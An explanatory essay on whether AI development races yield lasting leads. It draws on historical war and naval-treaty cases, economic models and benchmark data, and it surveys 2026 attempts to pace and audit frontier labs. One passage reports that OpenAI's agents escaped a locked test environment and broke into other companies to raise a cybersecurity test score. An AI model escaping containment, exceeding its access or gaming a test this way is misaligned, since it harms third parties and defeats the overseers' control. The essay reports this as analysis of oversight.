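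The fighting was brutal. Victorious troops killed wounded enemies and looted the dead, according to the Maclean's review *The Verdict of Battle*. But the rulers limited their claims. Maria Theresa lost a province but kept her throne, her army and the rest of her lands, so she had less reason to fight to the end than a ruler who stood to lose everything.

The historian David Bell, whose own work Whitman attacks in the book, called it often brilliant in a New Republic review but thought it ignored a good deal of inconvenient evidence. Rulers fought for glory as well as territory, and their wars usually cost far more than they gained. Most senior officers were aristocrats, and Bell thinks their code of honour may explain why they fought with restraint. The German states also belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, which gave them a shared legal framework and a habit of legal argument that had little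 equivalent elsewhere in Europe.

Losers outside Germany often rejected the result of a battle. After James II lost the English throne in 1688, his French allies refused to accept the outcome for some sixty years. Colonial wars and most civil wars did not follow Whitman's pattern, and neither did the wars of the French Revolution, in which the two sides did not recognise each other as legitimate states. Bell suggests that only a minority of the period's battles may fit, and that the "law of victory" was an ideal that rulers sometimes lived up to.

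Even the dispute over Silesia took more than one war to settle. Frederick went to war with Austria again in 1744. In the Seven Years' War, from 1756 to 1763, Austria joined France and Russia to try to recover the province. Bell notes that Frederick came close to losing everything, until one of his admirers happened to inherit the Russian throne. Austria then accepted the loss. So Whitman's best case is a clearer example of a limited claim than of a binding decision.

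The battle of Sedan was more decisive but settled less. In September 1870 the Prussians and their allies captured the French emperor there, and the army with him. Within days, politicians in Paris proclaimed a republic, which fought on until January. Neither side thought a battle could decide which nation a province's people belonged to, although it could decide which king collected their taxes. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine, arguing that the inhabitants were ethnically German. The French replied that the inhabitants had chosen to be French, and refused to accept the transfer as legitimate.

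After Waterloo in 1815, the winners treated Napoleon as a criminal and exiled him, but they made only limited demands on France, which kept most of its territory and its place among the great powers. France fought no other great power until 1854. The peace that followed its defeat in 1871 lasted slightly longer, even though France had not accepted its losses, so a resented settlement can also hold for decades.

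### A cap on battleships

Only custom limited a ruler's claims in Whitman's period, but in 1922 five naval powers agreed to a written limit on their preparations for war. The Washington treaty covered capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) gives the limits as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five also stopped building capital ships, with a few exceptions, and scrapped many that were under construction.

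Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack had to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender's. With a Japanese fleet at 70%, the Americans would be 1.43 times as strong, just under that. At 60%, they would be 1.67 times as strong.

Japan accepted the lower figure partly because an arms race would have heavily burdened its economy. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led its delegation, also saw that the cuts would bind the Americans, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The naval officer Yamamoto Isoroku, who had served in Washington and seen American car factories, later argued for staying in the treaty because he believed the United States could otherwise outbuild Japan by more than five to three, according to *Washington Naval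 Treaty*.

The cap did limit the number of battleships. Apart from a few that the treaties allowed, navies built no new ones until the mid-1930s. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* estimates that in the early 1930s the American fleet's heavy guns had about 173% of the firepower of Japan's, so Japan had about 58% of the American total, close to the agreed ratio.

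Some of the rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty let each country build any number of them, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. The maximum size became the standard, and navies raced to build cruisers that reached it. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded it. The treaty also let countries convert unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, within a separate limit. Japan built *Akagi* and *Kaga* this way, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

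Negotiators tried to close the cruiser gap at Geneva in 1927. According to EBSCO, Japan again asked for 70%, this time for the smaller ships, and the talks failed. Negotiators reached agreement in London in April 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps) extended the pause in building capital ships to 1936, except for some replacements still allowed to France and Italy, and capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan got close to 70% overall, but only about 60% in the largest cruisers.

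Many Japanese naval officers considered the London treaty a humiliation. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed it through, and Hamaguchi died the following year. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its moderates lost influence. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the Washington treaty required. It left the next naval conference in January 1936 after the other powers refused it equality. The limits expired at the end of that year, and in 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the tonnage the treaty had allowed.

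No court could rule on a complaint under these treaties, and a country that left faced no penalty except that its rivals could build too. The caps depended on every government continuing to prefer them to a race. Japan's ratio gave it no prospect of catching up, whereas a party that loses an election can win the next one. That made the limits easy to attack in Japan, even though Yamamoto was right that a race would be worse for the country. In 1940 the American Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single law.

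Monitoring was the easier part of naval treaties. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so rivals could count the hulls even when they misjudged the tonnage. Much of what current proposals to limit AI development would cover can't be counted this way.

### Cases chosen after the result is known

Historians already know how a case ended when they choose it. The Washington Naval Treaty looks like a success if judged by the 14 years it held, but like a failure if judged by Pearl Harbor. Whitman chose Silesia as his case, and Bell responded with the supporters of James II.

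Three rival navies with no court above them respected a cap on their most powerful ships for more than a decade. This is only one case, but it disproves any claim that such restraint never happens. Katō's reasoning also shows that at least one government saw a common rule as a gain for the weaker side.

The same case cannot show that the cap kept the peace. The powers signed the treaty soon after an exhausting war, when all of them wanted to save money, so it may have lasted because the rivalry was mild. It collapsed during an economic depression and after a war of conquest, either of which might have ended it whatever the ratio. Przeworski makes the same point in *How Democracy Works* about the fall of democracy in Germany and Chile, which scholars have blamed on the constitutions. He thinks nobody can tell whether different constitutions would have saved democracy in either country.

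One remedy is to collect every case of a given kind, whatever its outcome, so that awkward cases can't be left out. The political scientist Anne Meng did this for presidential elections. Stanford CDDRL's *Presidential Election Concessions* describes how she classified 638 elections in 107 countries by whether the loser clearly admitted defeat, made a vague statement or did not concede. A later version of the data, in *Presidential Election Concessions*, runs to 2024. Losing incumbents conceded more often than other losers, and fewer protests followed when the loser conceded. But candidates may be more willing to concede when the result is clear and the country is calm, so the concessions may not be what prevented the protests.

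A similar list for eighteenth-century wars would have to include the states that did not survive them. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided up all of Poland between 1772 and 1795, during a period when, in Whitman's account, a ruler who lost a battle could expect to lose only a province.

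## Does a lead in AI last?

A race is decisive only if the runner-up never gets another real chance. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The lead might change hands among the companies but not between the superpowers. Either pattern might end once AI systems do most of the research, even if it has held so far.

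### How a lead could become permanent

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, described a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give its holder "complete world domination". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that human-level AI was close and would arrive suddenly. American policy then focused on slowing China by restricting its access to chips.

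The argument that a lead lasts relies mainly on AI speeding up AI research. A lab with better AI does research faster and builds its next system sooner, and that system speeds up its research again. This is a strong form of carryover.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when such a lead would become permanent without anyone using force. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap in how many chips and data centres they have to run it.

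While hardware is plentiful, two equations describe how the gaps change each year once the leader's initial head start has ended:

change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The numbers a and d are usually negative, because rivals copy technology and catch up in using it. The number b measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and c measures the extent to which better technology widens use. The gaps close if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c, so copying and catching up must outweigh the feedback between technology and use.

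For example, suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's technology and twice its deployment, and that d is −0.2. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so a fourfold lead is twice as large as a twofold one.

| Assumptions | Technology lead after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy (a = −0.2), weak feedback (b = c = 0.1) | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Rivals copy (a = −0.2), strong feedback (b = c = 0.3) | 6.6 times | 168 times |
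| AI improves itself (a = +0.1), weak feedback (b = c = 0.1) | 21 times | over 70,000 times |

The second row shows that a lead can become permanent even when rivals constantly copy the technology and AI doesn't speed up its own research. The last figure is absurd, which shows a limit of the method. Sytsma notes that a lead that would otherwise grow without limit could settle at a large but finite size if followers tried harder as the gap grew.

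A shortage of chips slows deployment, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower. The leader earns more, so it can buy more hardware, which lets it use AI more widely and learn faster. If the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, and each unit of income gap adds 0.1 a year to the hardware gap, the lead grows whenever b is above 0.2. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays this growth but cannot stop it.

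### What the RAND simulations assume

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires an annual growth rate about 26 percentage points higher than the follower's. In the remaining runs the gap widened more slowly.

These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* between −0.3 and 0.5, so the assumption that a technology lead reinforces itself was built into about five-eighths of the runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (78%) reached the 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) did, and the lead closed in more than half.

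The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a chain of estimates. Improvements in AI software are now equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months. Sytsma assumes that automating research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of the software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader instead of spreading to rivals. If a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1.

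The length of the head start hardly affected whether a lead closed. About a fifth of the runs converged whether the leader's initial advantage lasted three months or two years. A longer head start made the gap larger in the runs that diverged, but even a short lead could become permanent if the feedback were strong enough.

Even with self-improving AI, the runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to get there. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. A strong package of measures against the leader's technology and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement, but only 12% of cases with it.

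Sytsma's model assumes that AI can replace any human worker, and it leaves out alliances, accidents and loss of control. Sytsma also cautions that economic dominance is different from the power to coerce. Within these limits, Sytsma shows how an economic lead could become permanent, and the remaining dispute is largely about the size of a few numbers.

### Several contests and no finish line

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas, including the best models, computing infrastructure, the spread of each country's technology abroad, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. An edge in one area does not automatically bring an edge in another, so each country could lead in some. Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More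 Complicated Than You Think*.

Kahl's areas overlap with Sytsma's three gaps, but Kahl and Sytsma make different assumptions about how the areas affect one another. If better models quickly led to more robots in factories, and more robots to better models, the separate races would merge into one. China's position suggests that the links are weak so far. It accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, but does not have the best models.

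The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that military AI has no finish line either. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. In their account, permanent victory depends on a decision to attack, and no level of technology brings it about automatically.

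They also argue that rivals learn from leaders. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Rivals also train their models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

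Most of these leaks depended on something the leader had released. A lab that used its best system only for its own research would give away much less, and a permanent lead would most plausibly begin with a system kept private in this way. Spies could still steal it, and Arbel and Tokson think the networked data centres of private companies are easier targets than nuclear secrets. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines. Those leads depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

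Graylin, a technology executive writing for the Asia Society, points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But four years would be a very long lead in AI, and the United States didn't use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The example is better evidence for Arbel and Tokson's point about the decision to attack than for the claim that leads are short.

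Graylin thinks AI is becoming a platform race, won by whoever gets the most people and companies to adopt their technology. He sees this as a game with no end and room for several winners. But a platform can also have strong carryover, because customers build their own products on it and then find it hard to leave. So even a rivalry with no end may become harder and harder for the loser to re-enter.

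### How often companies trade places

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year. The longest lead since then was o1's, at just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

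These figures count models, so they include the times when a company replaced its own leading model. The table gives the scores of top released models from three companies.

| Date | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.6 |
| End of February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.6 |
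| End of April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.3 |
| Mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 |

On these scores, Google led for about three weeks, from 18 November until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. OpenAI then stayed ahead for at least six months by replacing its own model three times. A company can therefore stay ahead much longer than any one of its models.

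The margins are also smaller than the measurement error. In February, the three companies' scores were within one point of one another. In June, Epoch's uncertainty range was 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5, so nobody could say with confidence which was better.

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each been equally likely to set every new record, about two-thirds of the 17 changes, or 11, would have moved the lead to another company. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and other companies have also competed. It gives no sign that leading strongly helps a company set the next record, although OpenAI's run in 2026 could be an early sign of some advantage.

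Other measures give a different leader. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described OpenAI as dominant until the previous autumn, followed by Google and then Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. Several business customers told Axios they avoided long commitments to one model so they could switch. This reduces carryover, because a company that loses the lead can win those customers back.

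Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, looked for signs that one company's success hurts the others. They examined 15 major launches using app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Total daily users rose after every launch, by an average of 13.7% within 30 days. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ChatGPT's user base grew.

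ChatGPT's share of users fell from 89% to about 79%, while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. On those figures, its rivals' combined daily users rose from about 15 million to about 105 million. Even a company with a small share could do well. Claude had about 4% as many users as Gemini but earned 61% more from its mobile app.

The data don't show that the launches caused the growth. The market was growing quickly anyway, some launches came close together, and press coverage may have attracted new users to every assistant. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also had no data on business contracts, where much of the competition takes place.

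So far, an expanding market has kept the stakes of each launch low, since a company that lost the top position could still gain users. The rivalry will probably become harsher when growth slows, because companies will then have to take customers from one another. Assistants that remember a user's preferences and past conversations may also become harder to leave.

### The same country has led throughout

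According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has been American, though different American companies have held the lead. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Graylin puts the gap at only two to three months and says it was once estimated at 12 to 14. Epoch's scores suggest a longer lag. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six months earlier. Some of the difference arises because Graylin also considers the popularity and low price of Chinese models. He says that in April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

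Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, or a seventh as much. Yet China has stayed roughly half a year behind. Under Sytsma's reinvestment loop, the gap would widen if the leader's hardware quickly improved its technology. The steady lag suggests that leaks and more efficient methods have so far offset the American advantage in chips, although that advantage may take years to have its full effect.

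Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify a model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The average gap is 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the recent average pace of 14 points a year. That is much longer than four months, so the lag depends on how one measures it. Part of the difference may come from unusually fast progress early in 2026, when OpenAI's best score rose by 6.6 points in a little over four months.

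A steady lead of several months is lasting but not decisive. China has never led on this index, yet its companies have kept competing, and each of their models has soon matched what the leader could do half a year earlier. Whether half a year matters depends on what the leader could do with it and how fast the technology moves in that time.

### Would this survive automated research?

So far, people have done most AI research, and leading labs have been a few weeks or months ahead. If AI systems took over that research, a lab with a better system might pull away.

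The index shows no such acceleration yet. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, gaining 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. A new method raised the pace once, but the pace has not kept rising. This is weak evidence, because steady gains on an index of test scores need not mean steady progress in research ability.

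A lab can also automate much of its research before the pace changes much. If AI does a quarter of the work instantly and people take as long as before on the rest, the lab finishes in three-quarters of the time, so it works only 1.33 times as fast. If AI does half of the work, the lab works twice as fast, and if AI does nine-tenths, ten times as fast. Growing automation might therefore make little visible difference for years and then suddenly make a large one. Automation increases carryover only if the leader's tools are better than its rivals', because labs that automate equally all speed up together.

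Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would create a lasting lead, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns. They expect shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to slow the leader, and rivals to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But the shortages wouldn't all help the follower. American companies have far more computing power, while China has been faster at building new power plants.

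Their argument also depends on the leader slowing down. Suppose a follower is always seven months behind. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.5 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they are 128 times as capable. The lag Epoch has measured could therefore stay the same while the lead became far more valuable. If progress later slowed for both sides, the capability gap would shrink again, unless the leader had already used it to shut the follower out.

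How much a growing lead would raise the stake depends on the runner-up's remaining chances. The table applies the formula from the first section to two companies, with a prize of 100 in every round and no cost of competing.

| Chance that the current leader wins the next round | Stake at a discount factor of 0.9 | Stake at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 182 | 198 |
| 90% | 357 | 481 |
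| 99% | 847 | 3,356 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the leader wins three rounds out of four, the stake is just under twice the prize, even when the companies are very patient. Most of the increase in the stake comes as the runner-up's chance of winning a round approaches zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, a runner-up with a 1% chance in each round faces a stake about two-thirds lower than one with no chance.

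## Attempts to limit and referee the AI race

AI developers have a reason to limit how fast anyone goes and how much a winner gains, because the stakes can be so large. In 2026, many people who build AI asked for such limits. By late November there was no common rule, but several companies had temporarily restrained themselves and a few outsiders had begun to inspect their work.

### Requests for a speed limit

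On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development.

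A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

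*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for slower progress now. It proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that parts of the second would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel, as the American universities did when they agreed to limit financial aid.

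Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. But he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the race. It could even prolong a lead, because rivals would have less to copy.

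In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Critics objected to the plan for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to keep the leader ahead, as the naval ratios kept Japan behind the United States. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too.

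### How long the pauses lasted

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's broader pause in September, and Reuters reported a shelved release.

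| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, ending around August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it is confident in new safeguards |
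| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Each pause followed a problem the company had found in its own systems, and the company itself decided what to stop and when to resume. None of the pauses bound a competitor. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

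These pauses show that a developer will give up some time when its own systems alarm it, but not that it would give up its place in the race. The median model holds the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a two-week pause is a real setback but usually a recoverable one. In Gan's model, permanent restraint by one lab produces about a quarter of the safety gain of a common rule, and these pauses were temporary.

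### What the White House Accord commits companies to

Six rival companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page accord calls for each company to set up its own controls and safety team, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee check that it fixes the problems they find. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements. Gan's model predicts that it would not slow the race because it commits the companies to common procedures without limiting their speed.

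The accord may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a court adopted that standard, a developer that skipped its audits might find it harder to defend a lawsuit after an accident. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. However, Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice-president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation on the day of the signing.

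Citing national security, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order showed that the government can impose restrictions on a developer, but it covered who could use one company's products and did not limit what Anthropic or its rivals could build.

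### Sharing the prize

Rivals could also keep racing but agree that the winner will gain less. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies promise to give away a share of their AI profits if those profits ever amount to a substantial part of the world economy. The promise costs little to make, because most companies will never earn that much.

The effect of a windfall clause on the race depends on who receives the money. Under Tullock's formula, two equal companies competing for a prize of 1,000 each spend 250. If the winner gives a quarter of the prize to the public, the gap between winning and losing falls to 750 and each company spends about 188. If the winner gives the same 250 to the loser, the gap falls to 500 and each spends 125. A clause that pays the public therefore reduces spending only half as much as one that pays the loser, unless the companies also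 care how the public's money is used.

A clause like this is hard to enforce when it falls due. A company that had won a decisive race might not have to obey a court, as one with a large but ordinary fortune would, so the clause is weakest when the stakes are highest. A company could also keep its reported profits below the threshold by spending the money on more computers. And the clause would cover only those who signed it, and a state-backed competitor has little reason to sign.

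Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, made a more general case for sharing in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argued that if AI vastly increases the total available to everyone, a fair share is worth nearly as much to each side as the whole, and fighting for the whole risks losing that share.

In a numerical example, two sides can split 4 units of resources equally, or fight and leave the winner with 3 and the loser with 1. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to a side, it prefers to fight only if its chance of winning is above 63%. If AI raises the total to 1,000, each side chooses between a certain 500 and a gamble that leaves it with 999 or 1, and it prefers to fight only if its chance of winning is above 90%.

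If every extra unit is worth as much as the last, however, the threshold stays at 50% even with the larger total. People probably value their second billion less than their first, but governments that worry about security may not see resources that way, because a rival with twice as much can threaten them however rich they are. Drexler's argument also depends on a promise to share that both sides believe, and the declining state in Powell's model cannot get such a promise.

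### What the referees may inspect and decide

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October it gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of model design.

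Most other evaluators get less access than METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

METR had already spent 11 weeks on a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, under broader redaction rights than the embedded team's agreement allows. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing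 the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a serious argument, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had thus publicly questioned Anthropic's reading of its own rule, but it had no power to settle the matter. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

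Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Bank regulators can fine a bank or restrict its business, and Formula 1's auditors could fine Red Bull and cut its testing time, but METR can only publish. The team's size is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, called six people a pilot and doubted that they could keep up with the documents a frontier lab produces.

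The auditors that companies promised to hire under the accord have an even vaguer job. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and give it a narrow scope, while another submitted to a thorough inspection, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

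| Referee | What it may see | What it may decide | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR team at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | What to publish, within the redaction rules | Working since October |
| Auditors under the accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | Their own findings | No common standard for auditors |
| US government testing centre | Systems that companies share voluntarily | No approval power over releases | No permanent head; no longer publishes its research |
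| US–China incident channel | What the other government reports | Nothing | Not yet operating in mid-November |

The government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, could in principle judge all the American companies by one standard. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was not making the federal rules public, which had already given smaller developers reason to complain.

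California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including the developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. This gives some force to promises that a company makes alone. But the fine is tiny compared with the market that the companies are competing for, and a company can rewrite its framework.

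The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a security crisis. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior people, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two sides also planned to exchange methods of testing advanced systems.

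President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The next day the American treasury secretary announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants, but it would not show whether either government had slowed down, and neither could punish the other for staying silent.

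### Benchmark scores as a scoreboard

AI companies cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to show who is ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports two results for the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with an alternative that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

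The foundation uses 62.7% as Astra's score when comparing it with other models, while OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test. Both scores are accurate, but the first measures a model under common conditions and the second measures a model with equipment built for it. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, so Astra was ahead on either figure. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model above 80%, though, the two companies' lawyers could have argued over which score counted.

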